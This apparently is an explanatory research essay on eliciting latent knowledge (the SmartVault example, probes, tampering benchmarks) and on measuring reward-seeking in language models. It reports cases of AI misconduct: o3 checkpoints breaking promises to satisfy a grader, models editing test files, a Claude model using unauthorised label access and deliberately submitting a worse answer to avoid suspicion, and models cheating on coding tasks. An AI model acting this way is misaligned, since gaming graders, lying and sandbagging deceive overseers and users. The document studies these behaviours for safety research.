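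## Questions whose true answer only the trainer knows

Reference solutions and rubrics let a grader judge work it could not judge unaided, but someone has to write them first. When an AI system's plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, people may be able to judge only how the results look. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered how to train a model to report what really happened in such cases.

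Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and a vast number of devices for stopping robbers. Nobody knows how to operate all the devices well, so an AI system does it. Its main part is a predictor, a network trained to forecast what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Stopping the robber would produce a good video, but so would replacing the stolen diamond with a fake or showing the camera an earlier picture of the room.

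To forecast the video correctly after such a trick, the predictor presumably has to represent the trick in its internal calculations. A person who sees only the video cannot tell what happened to the diamond, but the predictor could. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as ones where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering would be obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when people cannot check.

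### Two reporters with the same score

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. Write $z$ for the state of the predictor's calculations, $a$ for the actions and $v(z)$ for the predicted video. To a question $q$, the two reporters answer

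$$\text{translator: } T_q(z)\qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } H_q\big(a,\,v(z)\big)$$

where $T_q$ is the translation and $H_q$ is a person's judgment.

The two reporters give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, so training on the labels doesn't favor either one. Their answers differ when the camera footage is misleading. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. A system that chose its actions using the simulator's answers would still choose whatever looks good, including tampering.

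Predictable human errors, such as the doctor's distrust of positive tests in patients with runny noses, break the tie by letting the simulator fit the labels better than the translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos, and 20 contain a trick that reliably fools them. The simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the translator contradicts 20 of them. Random slips, like those of the lazy annotator described earlier, favour neither reporter, because neither can predict them.

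In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this harm.

- Penalise an answer only if a person confidently judges it worse than an alternative. Arbitrary habits in how people answer then cost the translator nothing.
- Train another AI to point out how the person might be mistaken, so that people withhold judgment in doubtful cases.
- Make the reporter learn from fewer examples. If it needs only 10,000, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is good enough, while a billion examples would require a rate of about one in a billion.
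- Look for the few examples that most influenced what the reporter learned, and discard them or label them again with more care.

They consider this part of the problem easier than the tie itself. If training favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so when a small number of them were wrong.

### Labels from someone who staged the theft

Better labels could also break the tie in the translator's favour, if they cover cases where an observer would be fooled but the trainer knows the truth by other means. Christiano and colleagues first propose that a person operate the vault, try to trick other people who watch the video, and then supply the labels. If she has hacked the camera and removed the diamond, she labels it as gone, whatever the video shows.

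Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer who considers three others finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. Training penalises a reporter that simulates this observer, because it gives the wrong answer, while the translator gives the right one, at least whenever the predictor has worked out the trick.

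However, another reporter could match these labels without translating anything. It would use human concepts to make the best inferences it could from the video and the actions. It would check for all hundred flaws, find number 9 and answer as the operator did. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video, it must have identified the flaw, so this reporter should be able to identify it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the translator would also be wrong, so in either case the two reporters would again do equally well.

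Their answers differ only when the vault's AI finds a trick that depends on something no human knows. The report's example is an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that no physicist understands. An operator could stage such an attack only by accident. The table shows how three reporters would answer "Is the diamond in the room?" after three thefts.

| What happened | Who can label it | Direct translator | Simulator of a typical observer | Best inference from human concepts |
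|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber leaves with the diamond in plain view | anyone | no | no | no |
| The operator hides the theft with a known kind of software flaw | the operator | no | yes | no |
| The AI hides the theft with an effect unknown to science | nobody | no | yes | yes |

The next proposal is to expand human knowledge until the last row has labels too. AI assistants would help people run experiments and learn new physics, and an operator could then use that knowledge to stage tricks. A reporter limited to the old concepts would get those cases wrong, but one that made the best inferences from the new concepts would get them right and still fail on anything the predictor had learned that people had not.

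Models might always know some things they cannot explain, because a network trained only to predict can acquire knowledge in a form that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds that way. The second model could easily cost far more to train.

Their last proposal along these lines avoids that drawback. People would adopt the most accurate predictive model that a computer search can find, instead of waiting to discover it through science. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so someone using it could predict every frame of the video and still not know how to label it.

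### What the counterexamples assume

The counterexample to the operator's labels works only if the reporter has enough computing time to make the necessary inferences, which it may not always have. If the operator encrypts a message, an observer with the same knowledge could take exponentially long to work out what it said. The translator has an advantage in hard cases because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computing time, combined with sufficiently hard questions, might therefore favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues found this more hopeful than the other penalties they had considered before, but they could not show that such questions exist. An encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for the predictor and both reporters to decode.

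The counterexample to AI-assisted science assumes that learning to predict is sometimes easier than learning to understand. It also relies on the researchers' own requirement that a solution add only slightly to the computation needed to train the system. They concede that someone might prove that people with good assistants can learn anything the system can. The counterexample to adopting the best model assumes that its concepts are very unlike human ones, though the researchers say language models may think mostly in familiar concepts that no one has identified yet.

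A simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world, while a translator needs only the links between that picture and the predictor's. A penalty on complexity therefore favors the translator only if the links are simpler than the picture, and they may not be. The report gives an example in which people live in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. These people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that drift and collide. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the objects are large enough, those patterns take more space than the rules people use to predict how the objects behave.

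In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, awarded to those that overcame every counterexample published by then. One winning idea uses the example of a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. What happens to the diamond hardly changes from one attempt to the next, but at some point the simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise sudden switches in the answer between similar situations. This fails if the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the description but reverses its meaning. The centre had to add further pessimistic assumptions to construct counterexamples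 to some of the winning proposals.

None of this is a prediction about what training will find. Christiano and colleagues want a method that is guaranteed to work however the predictor reasons, so they reject a proposal if it could fail at all, however unlikely the failure. They think it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would turn out to be a translator. They disagreed about whether a guaranteed method exists, and one of them put the chance at about 50%.

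### A diamond made of code

Experiments can show which rule a model learns in a particular case. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues simulated a small vault in Python. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and a few lines of code by a "protector" and a "robber" then change its contents. Three sensors report how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the printed list contains the word "Diamond". One program removes the diamond, leaves a rock of the same hardness, and rewrites the functions behind the shininess and text sensors, so all three sensors still indicate that the diamond is there.

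The training data has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted examples use only simple actions that never fool all three sensors, so the combined reading matches the truth. Of the untrusted examples, 40% have a real diamond and three positive sensors, and 10% have three positive sensors but no diamond. A model first learns to predict the sensor readings from the code. The researchers then try to get it to detect real diamonds, without true labels for the untrusted examples.

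The trusted examples cannot do this alone because they fit "the diamond is there" and "all the sensors report a diamond" equally well, just as easy questions fit both the translator and the simulator.

One of the better methods uses disagreement between sensors. If two sensors report a diamond and one does not, something like tampering has probably fooled those two. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell these mixed cases from consistent ones. They then used it to look for tampering in cases where all the sensors agreed.

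They scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real diamond gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Besides the code, they used three other datasets:

- stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and may deceive the auditor instead;
- texts with instructions for editing them, where the question is whether one particular condition applies;
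- programs with test cases, where a wrong program may pass every test.

On the diamond code, four methods beat the simple baselines, though Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close those methods came to a detector trained on the true labels. On the stories, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect, and some simple baselines tended to score fakes above real successes. The same probe helped less on the edited texts. On the programs, no method clearly beat the simplest baselines.

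The failure on programs is hard to interpret. The models did not predict the test results well (AUROC 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond sensors), so they may have had little knowledge to extract. The probe also depended on strong evidence left by failed tampering, which the texts and programs lacked. The successes are limited too, because nobody had trained a model to evade the detectors.

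### Models that make mistakes on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made it more likely that their models contained the knowledge they were looking for. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. On the addition task, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, it answers according to whether the city is in the eastern one.

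The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt. In those cases the right answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions with Bob's name in the prompt, where the two differ. They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

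$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them (calculated from unrounded scores). It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The share recovered varied by task, from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging whether a review was positive. This range excludes two tasks where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful figure.

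Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some on later layers, closer to the output, tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on familiar questions as the best probe from any layer. This choice needs no labels from Bob's cases.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without correcting them. A program learned the normal pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions, then flagged departures from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

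In a separate project, EleutherAI, a research group that had helped build these models, used them to test new probes meant to improve on an earlier kind. The new probes had to give paraphrases of a statement the same score and meet other conditions meant to single out truth. Averaged over all layers, the best combinations reached an AUROC of 0.648. The simplest supervised probe, which uses only the difference between the average internal numbers for true and false statements, reached 0.63. EleutherAI judged its experiments largely unsuccessful.

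These models are evidence that a probe trained on easy cases can generalise to the truth even when another rule fits its training data equally well. But they are a favourable case, because training rewarded each model for correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, which favoured keeping a representation of the truth. The fine-tuning was also light, adjusting only a small added set of weights. When the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights instead, the share recovered by the best probe fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared. Questions about sums and hemispheres also do not test the report's hardest case, a predictor whose concepts have no simple human counterpart.

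### Features that stand out more than truth

One way to look for what a model knows is to use labelled easy cases; another, unsupervised elicitation, uses no truth labels. A well-known version, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do other features, such as what a user believes, since someone who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation.

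Mallen and colleagues had already found some evidence of this in the quirky models. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when they trained it on all the data, even though being able to use all the data was supposed to be the advantage of needing no labels. With one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions reduced the method's recovery from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe's fell only from 87% to 83%.

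In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of such methods, as well as probes trained on easy questions, on three problems likely to arise in real use. No method did reliably well on any of them.

The first problem is that a method can pick up a distracting feature instead of the truth. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to distinguish right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. When the prompt added that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were true. Every method except some combinations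 of many probes produced labels that matched the speaker's political side better than the facts.

Imbalanced training data also caused problems. The task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, which is realistic because attacks are rare. Only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, without any of the imbalanced data. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

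For the last problem, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed true answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgments scores in the middle. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% would mean that scores varied as much for the value judgments as for the mathematics. Every method without full supervision stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well.

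Combining many probes, or mixing easy labels with unsupervised training, helped in some cases but fixed none of the three problems. The study did not cover methods that fine-tune the model, and its mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial enough that some methods just learned to tell the two sources apart. Still, the results suggest that the earlier successes were partly due to convenient data.

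Such failures would be hard to notice, because people need these methods most when they have no true labels to check them against. Even if the SmartVault operator's labels cannot guarantee a translator, she can stage a theft, keep it out of training, and use it to detect a reporter that merely repeats what observers believe.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make use of a model's tendency to simulate its evaluator. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, including its weaknesses. After training, the prompt describes a far better evaluator instead. If the model has learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would reward, it should then answer truthfully.

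In one of their two small experiments, a model had to tell a user whether his answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The trainer knew the right answer but deliberately rewarded some flattery. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for telling him so and $s$ for agreeing with him, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which corresponds to $s$. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed.

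Training with these descriptions cut the rate of false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%, compared with a model trained without them. Randomly shuffled descriptions did not produce these gains. But the result depended heavily on chance, since the model learned to respond strongly to the description in six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

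The other experiment trained the model on politically one-sided writing. Describing the slant of each example raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8% when the test prompt asked for an unbiased answer. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method recovered less than half of the drop.

The rewards in the addition experiment also made the task easier than the SmartVault's. If $s$ is spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model without the description gains nothing by being honest. With the description, the model can recognise when $s$ is below 1 and honesty earns more. Training therefore rewarded the truth under the stricter evaluators, and the model only had to extend this to an even stricter evaluator in the test. In the SmartVault, no evaluator during training could reward the right answer about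 a theft that relies on unknown physics.

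## A reasoning model that follows its beliefs about the grader

Harris and colleagues put a description of the evaluator in every prompt. In ordinary training, the model receives a task without this description, and a grader it never sees scores the result by preferences the task may not state. A capable model could infer those preferences from many scored tasks, or recall them from what it has read about how companies train AI. It would then have recovered the hidden information, but that information is what the grader likes, which may differ from what the user wants.

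*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and chooses its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scoring program of a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. "Belief" here means only something the model has learned and acts on as if it were true.

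Suppose a model is rewarded for agreeing with the doctor who distrusts positive tests, and it learns to withhold antibiotics from patients with runny noses. It then reads in the clinic's newsletter that her replacement trusts the tests. If the model has only learned a habit, it will keep withholding antibiotics, but if it is a reward-seeker, it will start prescribing them to those patients when they test positive. Either kind of model would have learned to match the first doctor's labels, but only the reward-seeker would have done so through a belief about the grader. The change is better for patients in this case, but the reward-seeker would also adapt to a replacement with worse judgment.

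*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, distinguishes reward-seeking from two things that often accompany it: reward hacking and metagaming. A coding model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" is reward hacking, but it may do so from habit, without representing a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker does honest work wherever it expects honest work to score well. Metagaming is reasoning about oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. A model can reason that somebody is probably testing it and then ignore what the tester wants. Reward-seeking is closer to the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

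The definition does not specify a motive. A model might pursue approval for its own sake, or to stop its developers from modifying another of its goals.

### Why a prompt is a poor test

The obvious test is to state a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. In one such test, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved near the end of training) had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. On tests designed to draw out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They therefore sometimes acted on the grader's preference without mentioning it in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning would miss those cases.

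Models can also recognise that they are being tested. One model's answer looked like loyalty to users, but it had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model by further training instead of stating it in the prompt. Their method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, has four steps.

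1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users like the longer for-loops.
2. A language model turns the description of each authority into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents state what the authority rewards but never how AI models respond, so the trained model has no behaviour to copy.
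3. One copy of the model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each style appears.

Write $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the other authority, $f$ for list comprehensions and $\neg f$ for for-loops. If $R_f$ is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measure is

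$$\text{grader gap}=R_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 75% of its programs and the second copy in 35%. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both authorities or gave them equal weight would have a gap of zero.

Teaching the model only about the grader would not show whether it seeks reward. Suppose a copy that has learned that the grader likes comprehensions uses them 70% of the time, and a copy that has learned that the grader dislikes them uses them 30% of the time. A reward-seeker would behave this way, but so would a model that wants to please its users and assumes the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments on models trained to please one known authority. The models changed their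 style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, which had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

Giving the authorities opposite preferences prevents that inference. The second copy controls for the possibility that reading thousands of documents about comprehensions leads any model to write more of them. Both copies read about both styles, so this effect should cancel out. If it added 10 points to each rate in the first example, the rates would be 85% and 45%, and the gap would still be 40 points.

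The researchers also used single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors as style pairs. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model gains nothing from them except an authority's approval. The rival authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least.

To average over styles and tasks, they measured the gap in log-odds:

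$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\operatorname{logit}R_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),\qquad \operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

A model that already uses a style almost all the time has little room to use it more. Going from 90% to 99% and going from 45% to 54% are both increases of 9 percentage points, but the first raises the log-odds by 2.40 and the second by 0.36.

### Checking the method on models with known preferences

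To test the method on models whose preferences were already known, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the authority it had learned to please. For comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

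On three other sets of tasks, the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership still gave the expected result, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model already favouring the grader. The sign of a single model's gap is therefore not a reliable guide to whom it tries to please. Comparing the gaps of two related models gives better evidence, because any accidental difference in how persuasive the documents are affects both models.

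A harder test used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained both on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, and both had learned to earn the reward by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three rival authorities, rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

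The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss model had apparently learned something broader than how to do that. Before seeing these measurements, Redwood had also noticed that this model reasoned more openly about reward than Kimi did. The evidence from Kimi is weaker. Its gaps were small or negative on one of the four sets of tasks, and the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

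### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one o3 reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of style, pair of authorities and direction, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or the EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma and on a set of ordinary programming exercises.

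The growth might occur because later checkpoints absorb documents better. The steady gaps between the other authorities do not rule this out on their own, because better absorption would enlarge an existing preference but leave a near-zero gap unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recall the documents, and found that neither adequately accounts for the growth.

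The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

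| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the first set did not teach it to lie. The second set nearly stopped it from lying, even though those documents said its developers wanted the task done whatever it took. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of lying well below its starting level, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

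In one transcript, the model from late in training recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered reporting that it could not complete the task, but reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would mark that as a failure. It then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

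A test of honesty normally rewards honesty, so a model like the late checkpoint could pass whenever it recognised the test's purpose. Further training has the same weakness. If developers penalise the lies they catch, the model may learn which situations they check, and correctly predicting the grader earns the same reward as being honest.

### How far the result extends

All the evidence of growth comes from a single run of one model family. The checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates of lying do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The earliest checkpoint was taken after the run had begun, and no comparison run had equal training on the same tasks without a grader. The increase therefore coincides with reinforcement learning, but we cannot tell from the experiment which part of the training caused it.

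The documents are another weak point. The researchers had to revise the recipe many times before it worked reliably, and copies that could state the new "facts" when questioned did not always recall them during a complicated task. A small gap can therefore mean the belief never took hold. Fine-tuning may also change a model in unintended ways, and a more capable model might recognise that the beliefs were implanted.

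This makes the first outside attempt at replication hard to interpret. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. Unlike the o3 study, it started from a checkpoint with no reinforcement learning at all. The result is real evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with automatic graders always produces reward-seeking. But the replication was a training course project using a method that is easy to get wrong, and OpenAI's run was probably much larger. An amount of training that has no effect on Olmo could still have contributed to the change in o3.

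### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during training and reported the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. That figure doesn't show whether the model acted on this awareness.

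The findings on Claude Fable 5 come closer to showing reward-seeking. The model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from ones that were not, and the distinction became clearer during training. When Anthropic altered the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So the representation affected what the model did, although interfering with a network can also lower its reward for other reasons.

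In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the hidden correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was considering what a human reviewer might conclude as well as its score, since it would have submitted the perfect answer if only the score had mattered.

### Breaking rules without mentioning a grader

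Reward can overcome a model's stated principles without any sign of a belief about graders. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking those two rules. This character training slowed the learning of harmful answers but did not prevent it, and the models also learned to cheat on coding tasks. Some effects of the character training survived. For example, on short written tasks unlike the coding environments, the character-trained models still cheated less often than the original model did after the same reward training.

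Nearly all of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that their rules did not cover the request, compared with only about a third of the original model's. A monitor that searches for mentions of graders would miss this reasoning because it is about the rules. The experiment did not vary the models' beliefs about the grader, so it cannot show whether they were reward-seekers or had learned a new habit along with an excuse for it.

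### Which strategies spread

A theory of when training favours reward-seeking would help to explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule, inspired by population genetics, for how behaviours spread under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share $s$ of attempts and has an average advantage $\bar A$ over the rest of its group, each batch of training raises its log-weight by

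$$\Delta\theta=c\,s\,\bar A$$

where $c$ is a constant fitted to one run. A behaviour that is twice as common therefore grows as fast as one that pays twice as well. Using both factors predicted how behaviours changed better than using their starting frequency alone. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure, which predicted the trick that would fool a grader first, multiplies two similar quantities.

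The rule also suggests why a variety of training environments matters. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut, which appears in 1% of attempts there and is useless elsewhere. A general strategy of working out what the grader checks appears in 0.1% of attempts in every environment and earns the same reward. Each batch comes from one environment. With five environments, a given shortcut can grow in only one batch out of five, so its average share of attempts is 0.2%, and it grows twice as fast as the general strategy. With ten environments, the two grow at the same rate. With 100, the shortcut's average share is 0.01%, and the general strategy grows ten times as fast.

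Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, formalises such pressures in a framework called trait selection decomposition. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* (2026), found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare, and that the boundary at which it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. The example above follows the same pattern, since halving the general strategy's starting share to 0.05% doubles the break-even number of environments to 20.

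However, variety favours general strategies of every kind for the same reason, including careful reading and honest attempts to do what the user asked. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only where graders reward something other than the task, such as when tests demand an unstated wording or rubric graders accept empty claims of success.

### What would count against this reading

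More runs like Olmo's would count heavily against the claim that training on graders teaches models to track graders, particularly if a check showed that the same copies remembered the documents and acted on them in other ways. It would also count heavily against the claim if the grader gap grew just as much when the model learned the same tasks by imitation, without a grader. That would point to general capability as the cause.

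To test the explanation based on variety separately, researchers could train one model on ten environments and another on a thousand, with equal computation and equally reliable graders, and compare their grader gaps. If the gaps were the same, variety would not explain why reward-seeking spreads. If the gap grew only when the graders were faulty, errors in the rewards would be the main cause of reward-seeking, and repairing the graders should prevent most of it.
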